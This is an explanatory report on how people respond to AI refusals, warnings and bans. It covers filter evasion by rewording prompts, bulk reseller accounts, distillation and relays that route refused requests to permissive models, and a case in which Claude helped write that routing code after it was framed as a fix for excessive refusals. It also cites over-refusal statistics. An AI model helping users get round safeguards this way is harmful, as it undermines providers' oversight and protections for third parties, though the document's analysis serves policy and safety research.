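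Nobody has measured how often users split tasks after a refusal. OpenAI found these cases by investigating suspicious accounts, so we can learn little from them about users who asked for a few ordinary components and never attracted attention.

### Image models: filtering words and judging pictures

Image services can use a prompt filter, which checks the words before the model generates an image, and an output filter, which checks the finished image. Users can get past a simple word filter by respelling a forbidden term or describing the scene without it. Neither change should help against an accurate output filter if the image still breaks the rules.

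Prompt filters and output filters both make mistakes. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested several image services with legitimate requests. All of them blocked prompts containing the word "nude", even one for a picture of visitors looking at a sculpture in a museum. All but Midjourney also blocked a request for a breastfeeding baby. In other tests, an output filter meant for explicit material blocked finished pictures of "a nationalist president". Users blocked in this way have good reason to reword the request.

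A group of people who want forbidden pictures can quickly learn to get around a block. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the forum 4chan and a Telegram channel, where people were using Microsoft Designer to make such images of celebrities. VentureBeat noted that Designer, a free image generator, ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

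Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) cited the research company Graphika, which found that 4chan users had competed daily for weeks to find wording that would pass the filters of popular image services. According to Columbia Journalism Review, users could get sexual images from Designer by describing what should appear in them without using sexual terms. Anyone who read the thread could use wording that others had already tested, so counting retries per account would understate this kind of persistence.

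Microsoft strengthened Designer's protections after 404 Media's report. The changes included tighter filtering of text prompts, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Microsoft also warned that users who repeatedly tried to make forbidden content could lose access. But DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes* reported that the company hadn't been able to confirm that the Swift images came from Designer. There seem to be no public figures on how many users stopped after the change, found new wording, or went to another tool.

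Later that year, an experiment in *Moderator* (2024) measured persistence more directly by paying participants $1 to try to produce forbidden content with an image model, and another $1 if they got past its moderation. Everyone quickly succeeded with the original model. With the moderated versions, 65% failed to produce the content within 15 attempts, and the rest needed 8.3 times as many attempts as with the original.

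The result suggests that better moderation can make evasion take much more work, at least for people starting from scratch. It doesn't show how many attempts people would make by choice, because the participants had a small financial incentive to continue and a limit of 15 attempts. The 4chan contests, by contrast, ran for weeks and combined the efforts of many people.

### Why a retry is weak evidence of bad intent

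Users who are wrongly refused also retry, and current models refuse many legitimate requests that look suspicious. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that wrongful refusals had almost disappeared on older test sets but ranged from 15.2% to 45.2% on a newer one. Researchers chose the prompts in these tests because they resemble harmful requests, so the rate in everyday use should be far lower. On one difficult set, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the harmless prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Users whose prompts were blocked by the classifier could not have gotten an answer by persuading the model, because the block didn't come from the model.

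In *Useless but Safe*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone with a harmless purpose keeps going after a refusal. They took 398 requests that looked harmful, gave each an innocent purpose, and simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. The simulated users could follow up in seven ways: explain their purpose, ask again with the purpose included, move to a related question, object to the refusal, rephrase without adding anything, stall, or briefly acknowledge the reply.

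Each user needed some harmless information, and the researchers scored how much of it the model provided. They also scored the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5, counting 4 or more as harmful, and used the highest score in each conversation. The ranges below cover the averages for the 14 models.

| Situation | Information need met | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| First reply, purpose not stated | 10.5–37.6% | 1.3–2.8 |
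| First reply, purpose stated | 25.2–72.1% | 1.5–2.9 |
| Several turns, purpose never explained | 15.3–49.6% | 1.7–3.3 |
| Several turns, purpose explained | 37.0–75.2% | 2.1–3.9 |

Explaining the purpose helped far more than objecting or rephrasing alone, so it often makes sense for an honest user to try a second or third time. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to supply something useful. Scoring also accounts for part of any rise in harmfulness, since one bad reply sets the score for the whole conversation.

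Zheng and colleagues gave every simulated user an innocent purpose, but a dishonest user can give the same explanation as an honest one. The Gemini user who described a request as a contest exercise did what an honest contestant would have done. Researchers who label conversations also face this difficulty. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for labelling adversarial conversations, has a category for people who exploit a model's earlier refusals or partial answers to pursue the same harmful goal. But it tells labellers not to treat a research or educational purpose as a pretext when it fits a normal, benign request.

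A retry is evidence of bad intent only to the extent that people with bad intent retry more often than everyone else. Suppose a service refuses 1,000 requests, 900 of them legitimate, and half of the legitimate users try again, compared with 80% of those with bad intent. That produces 450 legitimate retries and 80 malicious ones. Bad intent accounts for 10% of the refusals and about 15% of the retries, so penalising everyone who retried would mostly punish people the service had already wrongly refused.

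If only 100 of the 1,000 requests were legitimate, requests with bad intent would make up 90% of refusals and about 94% of retries. In both cases, knowing that a user retried adds little to what the service could have inferred from the accuracy of its refusals. These numbers are hypothetical, because nobody has published retry rates for either group. The content of the next attempt should be more informative. Narrowing a request to fit a stated purpose is different from disguising it, but this distinction can fail, as it did with the malware developer's harmless components.

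### When a person in distress calls it fiction

Some people who work around a safeguard are in danger themselves. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the suit the first of its kind against the company.

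According to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*, OpenAI said in its response to the suit that ChatGPT had given Adam information about a suicide hotline more than 100 times. It said he had found ways around the warnings, including by claiming that he was "building a character". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in ways the company had designed it to handle.

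The family says the safeguards had become weaker. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that OpenAI replaced this rule in May 2024 with instructions to let users feel heard and never end the conversation. It also alleges that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, which the company gave to the court. In June 2026, a Superior Court of California order on coordinating the ChatGPT product liability cases listed the Raines' suit among them.

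Adam's family and OpenAI disagree about whether ChatGPT meaningfully tried to stop him. A hotline message isn't necessarily a refusal, since the conversation can continue after it. He may have had little to evade if the family is right. If OpenAI is right, the repeated warnings were a sign of danger, and calling the subject fiction should not have been a reason to ignore it.

A person in distress may say a request is for a story to get past a warning, or because they find it easier to talk about a character than themselves. Novelists send similar messages for their work. Accepting the explanation too readily could lead to a death, but a punitive reply could drive away someone in distress.

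Chatbots differ greatly in how they respond when a user with suicidal thoughts declines suggestions to seek outside help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 simulated conversations in which the user kept declining. Eight chatbots usually stopped making the suggestion after the user declined once. At the other extreme, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept making it through nearly all of the ten times the user declined. But after the user changed the subject, it asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had also persisted for a long time, did so in 90.7%.

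Repeating the suggestion to get outside help may not be enough. Of the 8,818 replies that urged users to do so, only 2% asked what was keeping them from it. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeated a refusal word for word, the user either escalated or stopped replying. It proposes that the chatbot instead acknowledge the user's point of view and offer a constructive next step while keeping the safety limit in place.

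## What do users do after a warning, a suspension or a ban?

A refusal withholds one answer, but a warning means the user could lose the whole account, and a suspension or ban takes away access to it. Users who value their accounts therefore have a reason to stop what they were doing. Studies of social media, search engines and Wikipedia suggest that some users do stop, at least for a while. But most of these studies follow people for a single session or a few weeks, and only on the service that warned or blocked them.

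### Warnings on Twitter

In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested whether the threat of suspension reduces hate speech on Twitter. In July 2020, they searched recent tweets for a list of hateful terms and identified 5,754 new accounts that had used them. Over the next two weeks, Twitter suspended 59 of these accounts. The researchers then found 4,327 followers of the suspended accounts who had also used hateful terms in at least 3% of their tweets, and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of six warnings. Each warning was a public tweet telling the user that Twitter had suspended an account they followed, and that they could lose their own for using hateful language.

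Before the experiment, about 7% of these users' tweets contained a hateful term. In the week after a warning, that share fell by 0.7 percentage points compared with the control group, a reduction of about 10%. The most effective message may have reduced it by 15–20%, but the six messages' results were too close to rank with confidence. After a month there was no detectable effect. Yildirim called the effect temporary in *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2021).

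The effect is small, but users got only one warning, from a stranger with about 100 followers. A warning from Twitter could have been far more credible, although it might also have made some people angrier. The researchers saw no backlash against their own tweets and couldn't test whether an official warning would cause one.

It is less clear why the warnings worked. If users were weighing the consequences of losing their accounts, the messages that stressed those consequences should have worked well, but they were the least effective. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the tweets may have made people think about their language. That would also explain why the effect wore off. The word list is also a problem, because a user who switched to insults that weren't on it would have appeared to improve.

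Another difference from AI services is that the threat reached the Twitter users through news that someone they followed had lost an account. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so most AI users never see anyone else being punished, and a provider's own warning has to convey the threat by itself.

### Warnings to people looking for illegal images

Researchers have tested warnings more thoroughly on people who look for sexual images of children. Because researchers can't offer anyone illegal material, the criminologist Jeremy Prichard and colleagues used legal or merely suspicious substitutes. They built a working bodybuilding website in Australia and placed fake advertisements on it for two other sites. One offered legal pornography with young-looking women, and the other offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Men who clicked on an advertisement either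 went straight to the advertised site's entrance page or saw a full-screen warning first.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates crime prevention programmes, summarises both randomised trials. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) gives the full results of the second, which had 528 participants. The table shows the share of men who tried to enter each site.

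| Site advertised | No warning | Text warning | Text with animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal pornography with young-looking women | 73% | 48% | Not tested |
| Free pornography in exchange for a sexual image | 60% | 43% | 38% |

In the first trial, men saw a warning that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. It deterred about a third of those who would otherwise have gone in. In the second trial, the text was a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and the animation showed a man being arrested after sharing such images.

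Some people will leave at any full-screen message, whatever it says, because it adds a step. The first trial offers some evidence that the content mattered too. It also tested messages about harm, which had smaller effects that weren't statistically reliable, according to *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026). But the groups that CrimeSolutions compared had only about 100 men each, so chance could account for some of the difference between messages.

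A bigger limitation is that each trial measured one decision on one visit. A man who turned back might have given up, or he might have found a real site later. The participants had also clicked on an advertisement they saw while reading about fitness, so they were probably less committed than someone who sets out to find illegal material.

### How many people search again

Search engines and pornography sites can observe what real users do after a warning. In Britain, Pornhub began showing a warning and a chatbot to people whose searches suggested they wanted sexual material involving children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that 82% of the 2.8 million users shown the warning didn't make another such search in the same session. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* that most of those who stopped stayed on Pornhub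 and watched legal videos.

A repeat rate alone doesn't show how many people the warning stopped, because some would only have searched once anyway. Umbach and colleagues had this problem in their study at Google. In March 2025, news broke in Denmark that the police had arrested a former politician over child abuse material. Danes searching for the story added sessions with a single suspicious query to the study's comparison group. These sessions looked just like those of offenders who had searched once and stopped.

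To get around this, Umbach and colleagues compared changes over time in nine countries that got a new Google warning and five similar countries that had no warning. Google has shown a warning above the results of such searches since 2013, and in most countries it mainly told people how to report illegal material. The new version, which replaced it in February 2025, stressed the consequences of looking for such material and offered confidential help. The sample covered about a million sessions, from three weeks before the launch to 14 weeks after it.

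The new warning reduced the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points. When the researchers used only European countries, the reduction was 5.6 points. The effect took about two weeks to become statistically significant and stabilized after about seven. The study compared the new warning with an older one, so the effect of having a warning at all could be larger. The figures also cover only repeat searches within a session, which can last from a few minutes to a day. Someone who came back the following week or switched to another search engine would count as a success. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Google.

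The least encouraging result comes from Ahmia, a search engine for sites on the Tor network, which hides its users' identities. Ahmia blocks searches that contain any of about 1,300 banned terms and shows a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. In September 2025, Ó Ciardha and colleagues replaced the warning with a rotating set of nine messages for 70 days. Over the whole study, which included the 70 days before the change, Ahmia received 19.6 million searches, and 3.1 million of them triggered a warning.

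After the change, the share of warnings that led to a click for help rose from 8.73% to 15.67%. A clearer page layout explains part of the rise, since even a neutral message reached 12.17% on days when Ahmia chose messages at random. On those days, the strongest message, which described the harm to children, raised the odds of a click by 76% compared with the neutral one. But the share of searches that triggered a warning for banned material did not clearly change after the launch, and no message did better than another at reducing it.

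The new messages may have failed to reduce searches partly because a threat of arrest is hard to believe on a network designed to prevent tracing. Ó Ciardha and colleagues offer another explanation, that earlier measures had already discouraged many people. Between 2017 and 2024, searches for such material on Ahmia fell by 57.7% while the site's total traffic doubled. The earlier measures may have had a lasting effect, but users may also have learned that Ahmia would show them nothing and gone elsewhere. Ahmia doesn't track individuals, so its data can't separate these explanations.

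Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 people who look for such material. Among those who had seen a warning, 17% said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. The latter figure doesn't separate people who changed their behaviour from those who only reflected on it, and the survey would have missed people who had stopped searching altogether.

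These studies are the closest comparison for OpenAI's new interventions against sexual material about children, which also combine a warning with an offer of help. They suggest that the interventions will lead more people to seek help and modestly reduce repeat attempts, with the clearest results among people who haven't made much effort to find the material.

### What blocked Wikipedia editors do next

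Wikipedia keeps a public record of every temporary block, which is a heavier penalty than a warning. In *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) used this record to follow 6,026 editors for six months after their first block. Moderators had blocked them for personal attacks, harassment, repeatedly undoing other people's edits or otherwise disrupting the site. Half of all temporary blocks lasted a day or less.

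Of these editors, 15.4% were blocked again within a week and 38.5% within six months. The paper's introduction gives a six-month figure of 18% for "established members", but the 38.5% figure matches the sample and definitions in the results. About 30% stopped taking part in discussions within six months, a third of them during the block. Editors who had been more active before the block were less likely to leave and more likely to offend again.

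Editors blocked for more than a day were just as likely to reoffend as those blocked for less time, but more of them left within a month (30%, compared with 24%).

Editors' responses to the block predicted their later behaviour better than its length did. Those who apologised were less likely to reoffend, and those who challenged the moderators were more likely to. Editors whose appeals succeeded did especially well, even though the typical successful appeal shortened the block by only 22 hours. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil argue that people follow rules more readily when they think the system has treated them fairly.

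But moderators grant appeals mostly to people who admit fault and promise to improve, so they may have picked people who would have behaved anyway. The study is observational, so it can't separate the two explanations. If fairness does matter, it matters a lot for AI providers, whose notices often give users little idea of what they did wrong.

The study is a poor guide to determined misusers for two reasons. It excluded accounts that seemed to exist only to cause trouble, along with anyone who had been active for less than a month. It also tracked accounts rather than people, so some of the 30% counted as having left may have abandoned a blocked account and kept editing from a new one.

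### What a repeat rate would mean for an AI service

A comparable figure for an AI service would be the share of warned or banned users whom the provider catches again within a set period. Anthropic's half-yearly totals of bans and appeals don't show this share, because they count accounts rather than people. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described a system that looks for people who return after a ban, but did not say how many it finds (O'Leary, 2026).

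Even with such a figure, readers would need to know what share of returning users the provider recognises, because missing more of them lowers the reported rate. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people and later catches 100 of them on new accounts, for an observed return rate of 10%. If it recognises half of the people who return, the true rate is 20%, and if it recognises one in five, the true rate is 50%.

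The observed rate of return can also rise when fewer banned users come back. If 300 of the 1,000 return one year and the provider recognises a fifth of them, it counts 60. If only 200 return the next year but it recognises half, it counts 100. O'Leary described OpenAI's detection system in a letter that followed a case where the system had missed someone.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violating the company's rules on violence. OpenAI banned the account after staff reviewed it. Staff also considered referring the user to the police, but O'Leary wrote that they hadn't identified "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral at the time. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* reports that the user had discussed scenarios involving gun violence and that some members of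 OpenAI's safety team had urged the company to alert the authorities.

Eight months later, on 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that included an attack on the town's secondary school. She killed eight people and injured dozens more before killing herself, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch reporting.

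After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account and shared it with the police. The company already had a system for finding people who open new accounts after a ban for violence, but the system hadn't found her.

On 26 February, after a meeting with Canadian ministers, O'Leary said OpenAI would keep improving its criteria for police referrals, working with the Canadian government and experts. It would also set up direct contacts with Canadian police and point users in distress to local help. It would strengthen its detection of people who return after a ban, giving priority to the most dangerous, and regularly reassess how much evidence its automated systems need before they flag possible violence.

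O'Leary added that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria in the preceding months and would refer the first account to the police if it found the account today. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

OpenAI originally banned the user without alerting anyone who could have checked on her. The ban made her aware that the company had noticed her, and OpenAI could no longer see what she did on that account. A referral to the police might not have prevented the attack, since nobody knows what they would have found or done, but it wouldn't have depended on OpenAI recognising her when she used ChatGPT again.

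### Did she evade the ban, or did OpenAI let her back in?

OpenAI says a detection system was in place and the user got past it. In the letter, O'Leary treats the user's second account as a reason to improve the system to "better prevent attempts to evade our safeguards".

Victims and their families give a different account in their lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman. According to Mother Jones, the suit brought on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with catastrophic injuries, describes the ban as a one-off deactivation that was easy to get around by following OpenAI's own instructions. It cites a help article that allegedly explained how people with deactivated accounts could register again immediately. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI prioritized keeping customers over safety.

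OpenAI may have been trying to find returning users while also publishing instructions for how to come back. If the plaintiffs describe the help article accurately, "evasion" is a misleading word for what happened, because a user who followed the article would have been doing what the company suggested. OpenAI also wouldn't have distinguished people who lost an account over a minor problem from people it had banned for violence. But the allegation doesn't establish that this user read the article, and she may have opened a second account without any instructions.

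The second account may not have been new. Mother Jones reported that the public did not know its contents or dates. If she opened it before June 2025, OpenAI's mistake was to ban one of her accounts and overlook another. Fixing that would require something other than stopping banned people at registration.

OpenAI's latest court filing suggests that she kept using ChatGPT after the ban. The plaintiffs claim that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI disputes this and says she complained about the newer updates after ChatGPT repeatedly gave her cautious answers. OpenAI had banned her first account months earlier.

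In the same filing, OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The company presents these numbers as evidence that its safeguards worked. They also show that refusals did little to deter her, and each refusal was a signal OpenAI could have used. If many of them came from the second account, its behaviour could have brought it back to a reviewer even if OpenAI didn't know it was hers. Without a breakdown by account, outsiders can't judge how many warning signs OpenAI missed after the ban.

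More of the chats may soon become public. Bot Mutiny reports that in the days before 7 December 2026, a federal judge refused to keep all of them sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively.

The litigation has grown since the spring, with 30 new plaintiffs in September bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province then sued as well (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

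OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia rather than California (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). On 7 December, it asked federal courts to dismiss them, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It says it is not in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. The Gebala suit argues that OpenAI took on this kind of duty by letting ChatGPT act as an unlicensed therapist. If the courts accept that argument, closing an account may not be enough to meet a provider's obligations in such a case.

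One case can't show how often banned users return. Threat assessment experts told Mother Jones that attackers often get past technology companies' restrictions and keep refining their plans. The experts were drawing on their experience with people who became dangerous, and they would have had little reason to meet anyone who gave up after a ban.

### Buying a way back in

A company that wants millions of answers needs thousands of new accounts to return, not just the one a person acting alone would need, and it can get them from resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how these resellers open accounts in bulk under false identities, or take over the credentials of legitimate customers, and then pass other people's requests through those accounts. Many of the resellers' customers are in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models.

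Anthropic found the largest networks while investigating distillation, or training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic objects to covert campaigns that copy Claude's abilities without permission, and it attributes such campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The table shows its figures for four of them. The last column is simple division and assumes that every account was active throughout the period.

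| Company | Accounts | Traffic | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 exchanges in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 requests in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days | About 6 |

An account that sends six requests a day looks like an ordinary customer's, unlike one that sends 860, so a provider that examined Moonshot's accounts one at a time would have had little reason to ban any of them for their volume.

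Alibaba provides the clearest example of an organised return after a ban. It reached Claude through two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. The ban presumably cost money and caused some disruption, but the spare pool suggests that Alibaba or its suppliers had expected to lose accounts. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

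Fraudsters use these suppliers too. One Chinese studio used resellers to obtain and rotate its access to Claude, which played many of the supposed members on the studio's more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these characters talking with at least 25,000 people. Anthropic also says that researchers linked to foreign states used relays to reach Claude for life sciences work.

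A company with no access to a model can still buy other people's conversations with it. Some resellers keep copies of the conversations that pass through them and sell these to AI companies. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect them. Banning every account that SenseTime controlled wouldn't have stopped it from buying transcripts from resellers.

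Anthropic has changed its enforcement in response. It now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before it acts, instead of banning them one by one, and it can require suspicious users to prove their identity. Claude also now provides a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version, which makes each transcript less useful for a rival to copy. Unlike a ban, this works even if Anthropic doesn't recognise a returning customer.

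All of this is Anthropic's account of its competitors, and the company says it chose its most notable cases. The totals include only what it detected. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. If that number falls next year, Alibaba may have given up, or it may have avoided detection by copying Moonshot's approach of spreading requests thinly over many accounts.

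Bans can also harm people who didn't choose to break the rules. When a reseller uses stolen credentials, the account's owner may lose access because of what the reseller did. A reseller's customers may not know where their requests are going, too. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, which would mean those customers used a forbidden route without choosing to.

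### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

People also look for ways around a block when they have broken no rules. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it stayed unavailable until late April. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied how the block affected programmers and looked for signs that Italians were getting around it.

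Their two indicators were how often people searched Google for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and how many people used Tor. For each, they used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block.

On the first working day after the block, search interest in VPNs in Italy was 52.2 points higher than expected, and over the working week it was 20.6 points higher on average. These are points on Google's standardised scale, not percentages of all searches. The number of people who reached Tor through its unlisted entry points rose by about 9.4% over the week, while ordinary use of Tor barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky think people preferred the unlisted route because a website is less likely to recognise and refuse it.

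The researchers had no daily data on VPN use, so they couldn't tell whether people who searched for a VPN went on to use one. Searches fell over the next three days, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people had found what they needed, but some may have given up or decided to wait. The rise in Tor use is better evidence that behaviour changed, although it involved far fewer people and it isn't known how many of them were trying to reach ChatGPT.

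The block affected some Italians' work, so they clearly did lose access, at least at first. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the coding site GitHub during the first two working days of the block, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer problems in their projects.

The Italian block differed from a ban in ways that could make users either more or less likely to return. Italians only had to hide their location, whereas a banned user has to hide their identity. Italians also faced no penalty for trying, and many wanted ChatGPT for their jobs. But employers often forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers, and everyone knew the block might be temporary. The study is therefore better evidence of how quickly ordinary people start looking for a way back than of how many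 banned users succeed. It also didn't measure how many Italians gave up on ChatGPT and switched to AI tools that weren't blocked, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

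## Where do users go when one model becomes too hard to misuse?

Moving to another tool is the hardest response for providers to observe, because the user's next request goes elsewhere. Providers mostly learn about it from users who moved only part of their work. Researchers have also counted what appeared on public websites after a service closed or tightened its rules.

A user can switch to a weaker model from the same provider or to a rival's hosted model (one that runs on the rival's servers), run an open-weight model, or carry on without AI.

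| Destination | Quality lost | Cost and convenience | Who can still see the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, same provider | A lot on expert tasks, little on simple ones | Same account, often a lower price | The provider, as before |
| Rival's hosted model | Depends on the rival | A new account and perhaps a second subscription | The rival; the first provider sees only what stays |
| Open-weight model | Depends on the user's hardware | No subscription, but some setting up | No provider, unless a company hosts the model |
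| Tools without AI | Mostly speed and scale | More labour or skill | Whoever meets the results, such as social media platforms, banks or the police |

These losses matter more for some tasks than for others. Almost any model can write a polite email for a scammer, but few can help an expert plan experiments.

### A weaker model from the same provider

Anthropic puts stricter safeguards on its recent models than on its older ones, because its tests showed that the older ones couldn't meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biological research. If a recent model refuses a request, the user can therefore still find an older, less guarded one on the same service.

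In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a life scientist who was using Claude from a region where the company doesn't offer it. The scientist's research could help protect people from a disease or make the disease more dangerous. Over several weeks, the scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the scientist switched to Haiku 4.5.

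Anthropic says its classifiers kept the scientist from using its stronger models for the work. It estimates that Claude's help was mostly clerical and that a stronger model would have contributed much more. The company is assessing its own safeguards here, and it doesn't say how often the scientist tried a stronger model first.

This is the easiest kind of displacement for a provider to tolerate. The conversations stayed in Anthropic's records, so its investigators could read them and judge how much the model had helped. Anthropic can also retire a weak model or add safeguards to it. But this displacement is safe only while the weakest models remain weak, and each generation of cheap models tends to be more capable than the last.

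Users also have no reason to switch to a weaker model if the stronger one answers. In another case in the same report, a reseller's customer got Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The subject was sensitive, but not one that the classifiers block.

### A rival's model

The fullest account of a user moving to a rival begins in May 2026, when one of Anthropic's classifiers stopped someone from getting help with a life sciences grant application. The application described civilian scientists, but the potentially dangerous research would take place at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, Anthropic was worried enough to investigate.

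Anthropic's investigators found a relay platform that passed requests to AI models on behalf of dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised where the requests came from and sent them through a service that didn't keep their content. Its developers also used Claude to build the platform, getting access through resellers and accounts under false identities. They described the scientists as customers who were sensitive to being blocked, and had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

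Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform again using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through services that kept no content.

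The operator then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. A pre-release test used requests that Claude normally refuses, and the platform failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also kept helping to edit documents from the research that had prompted the investigation.

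The fallback to other models existed before the bans, so the refusals seem to have prompted it. The bans instead led the operator to open new accounts. The new routing also kept requests that a classifier would have blocked from reaching Claude, which removed the kind of signal that had exposed the platform.

OpenAI has also seen covert influence operations divide their work. In October 2024, it reported disrupting "Stop News", a Russian operation that ran websites posing as news outlets in Africa and the UK. A year later, OpenAI reported that the operation had returned to ChatGPT and that OpenAI had banned the new accounts.

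The original operation had used an unusual number of AI-generated images. After its return, it asked mostly for text and rarely for images. It also had ChatGPT write scripts for short news videos and, in the most elaborate cases, prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video models. Some of the videos featured an AI-generated newsreader that OpenAI's models don't appear to have produced. OpenAI couldn't confirm which services the operation had used.

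The operation seems to have made fewer AI images overall, rather than just moving its image requests elsewhere. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign influence operations, also found that the use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" after OpenAI and Meta published their reports. An outside agency has to rely largely on what an operation publishes, whichever tool made it. The new interest in video may have had little to do with enforcement, since video models were improving at the same time. The videos didn't bring the operation much influence. One reached 63,300 views, but the operation's main X account had only 172 followers in August 2025.

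OpenAI and Anthropic each caught the operator of another influence operation. OpenAI's *Operation "A2Z"* (2024) describes a network of about 150 accounts on X and Facebook, many of which praised the government of Azerbaijan. The operator used OpenAI's models to invent personas, analyse other people's posts and draft replies. OpenAI cut off the operator's access in June 2024. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an operation, and OpenAI used Anthropic's published findings to link it to the same operator.

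OpenAI presents the case as an example of how such groups "can hop between models". Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) took it as a sign that the operator was using both companies' tools. OpenAI doesn't say when the operator started using Claude, and an operator who already used it before June 2024 wouldn't have needed to move. The case therefore shows that the operator kept using AI after one company's ban, but not that the ban caused a switch.

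### An open-weight model

Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but other people can remove the refusals and publish the altered models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 such original models published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after new software automated the process in late 2025.

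Copies make these models hard to remove. Three accounts published 52% of the models, and one has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. According to 10a Labs, copies of its files still circulate.

These figures are approximate, because an AI classifier sorted the models and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) gathered 17,104 models from Hugging Face that seemed related to the removal of safeguards. The number hasn't necessarily fallen since then, because a search also finds models that merely mention the subject, and 10a Labs discarded about 30% of its candidates as false matches. Both studies measure the supply of these models, not how many people turned to one after a hosted service caught them.

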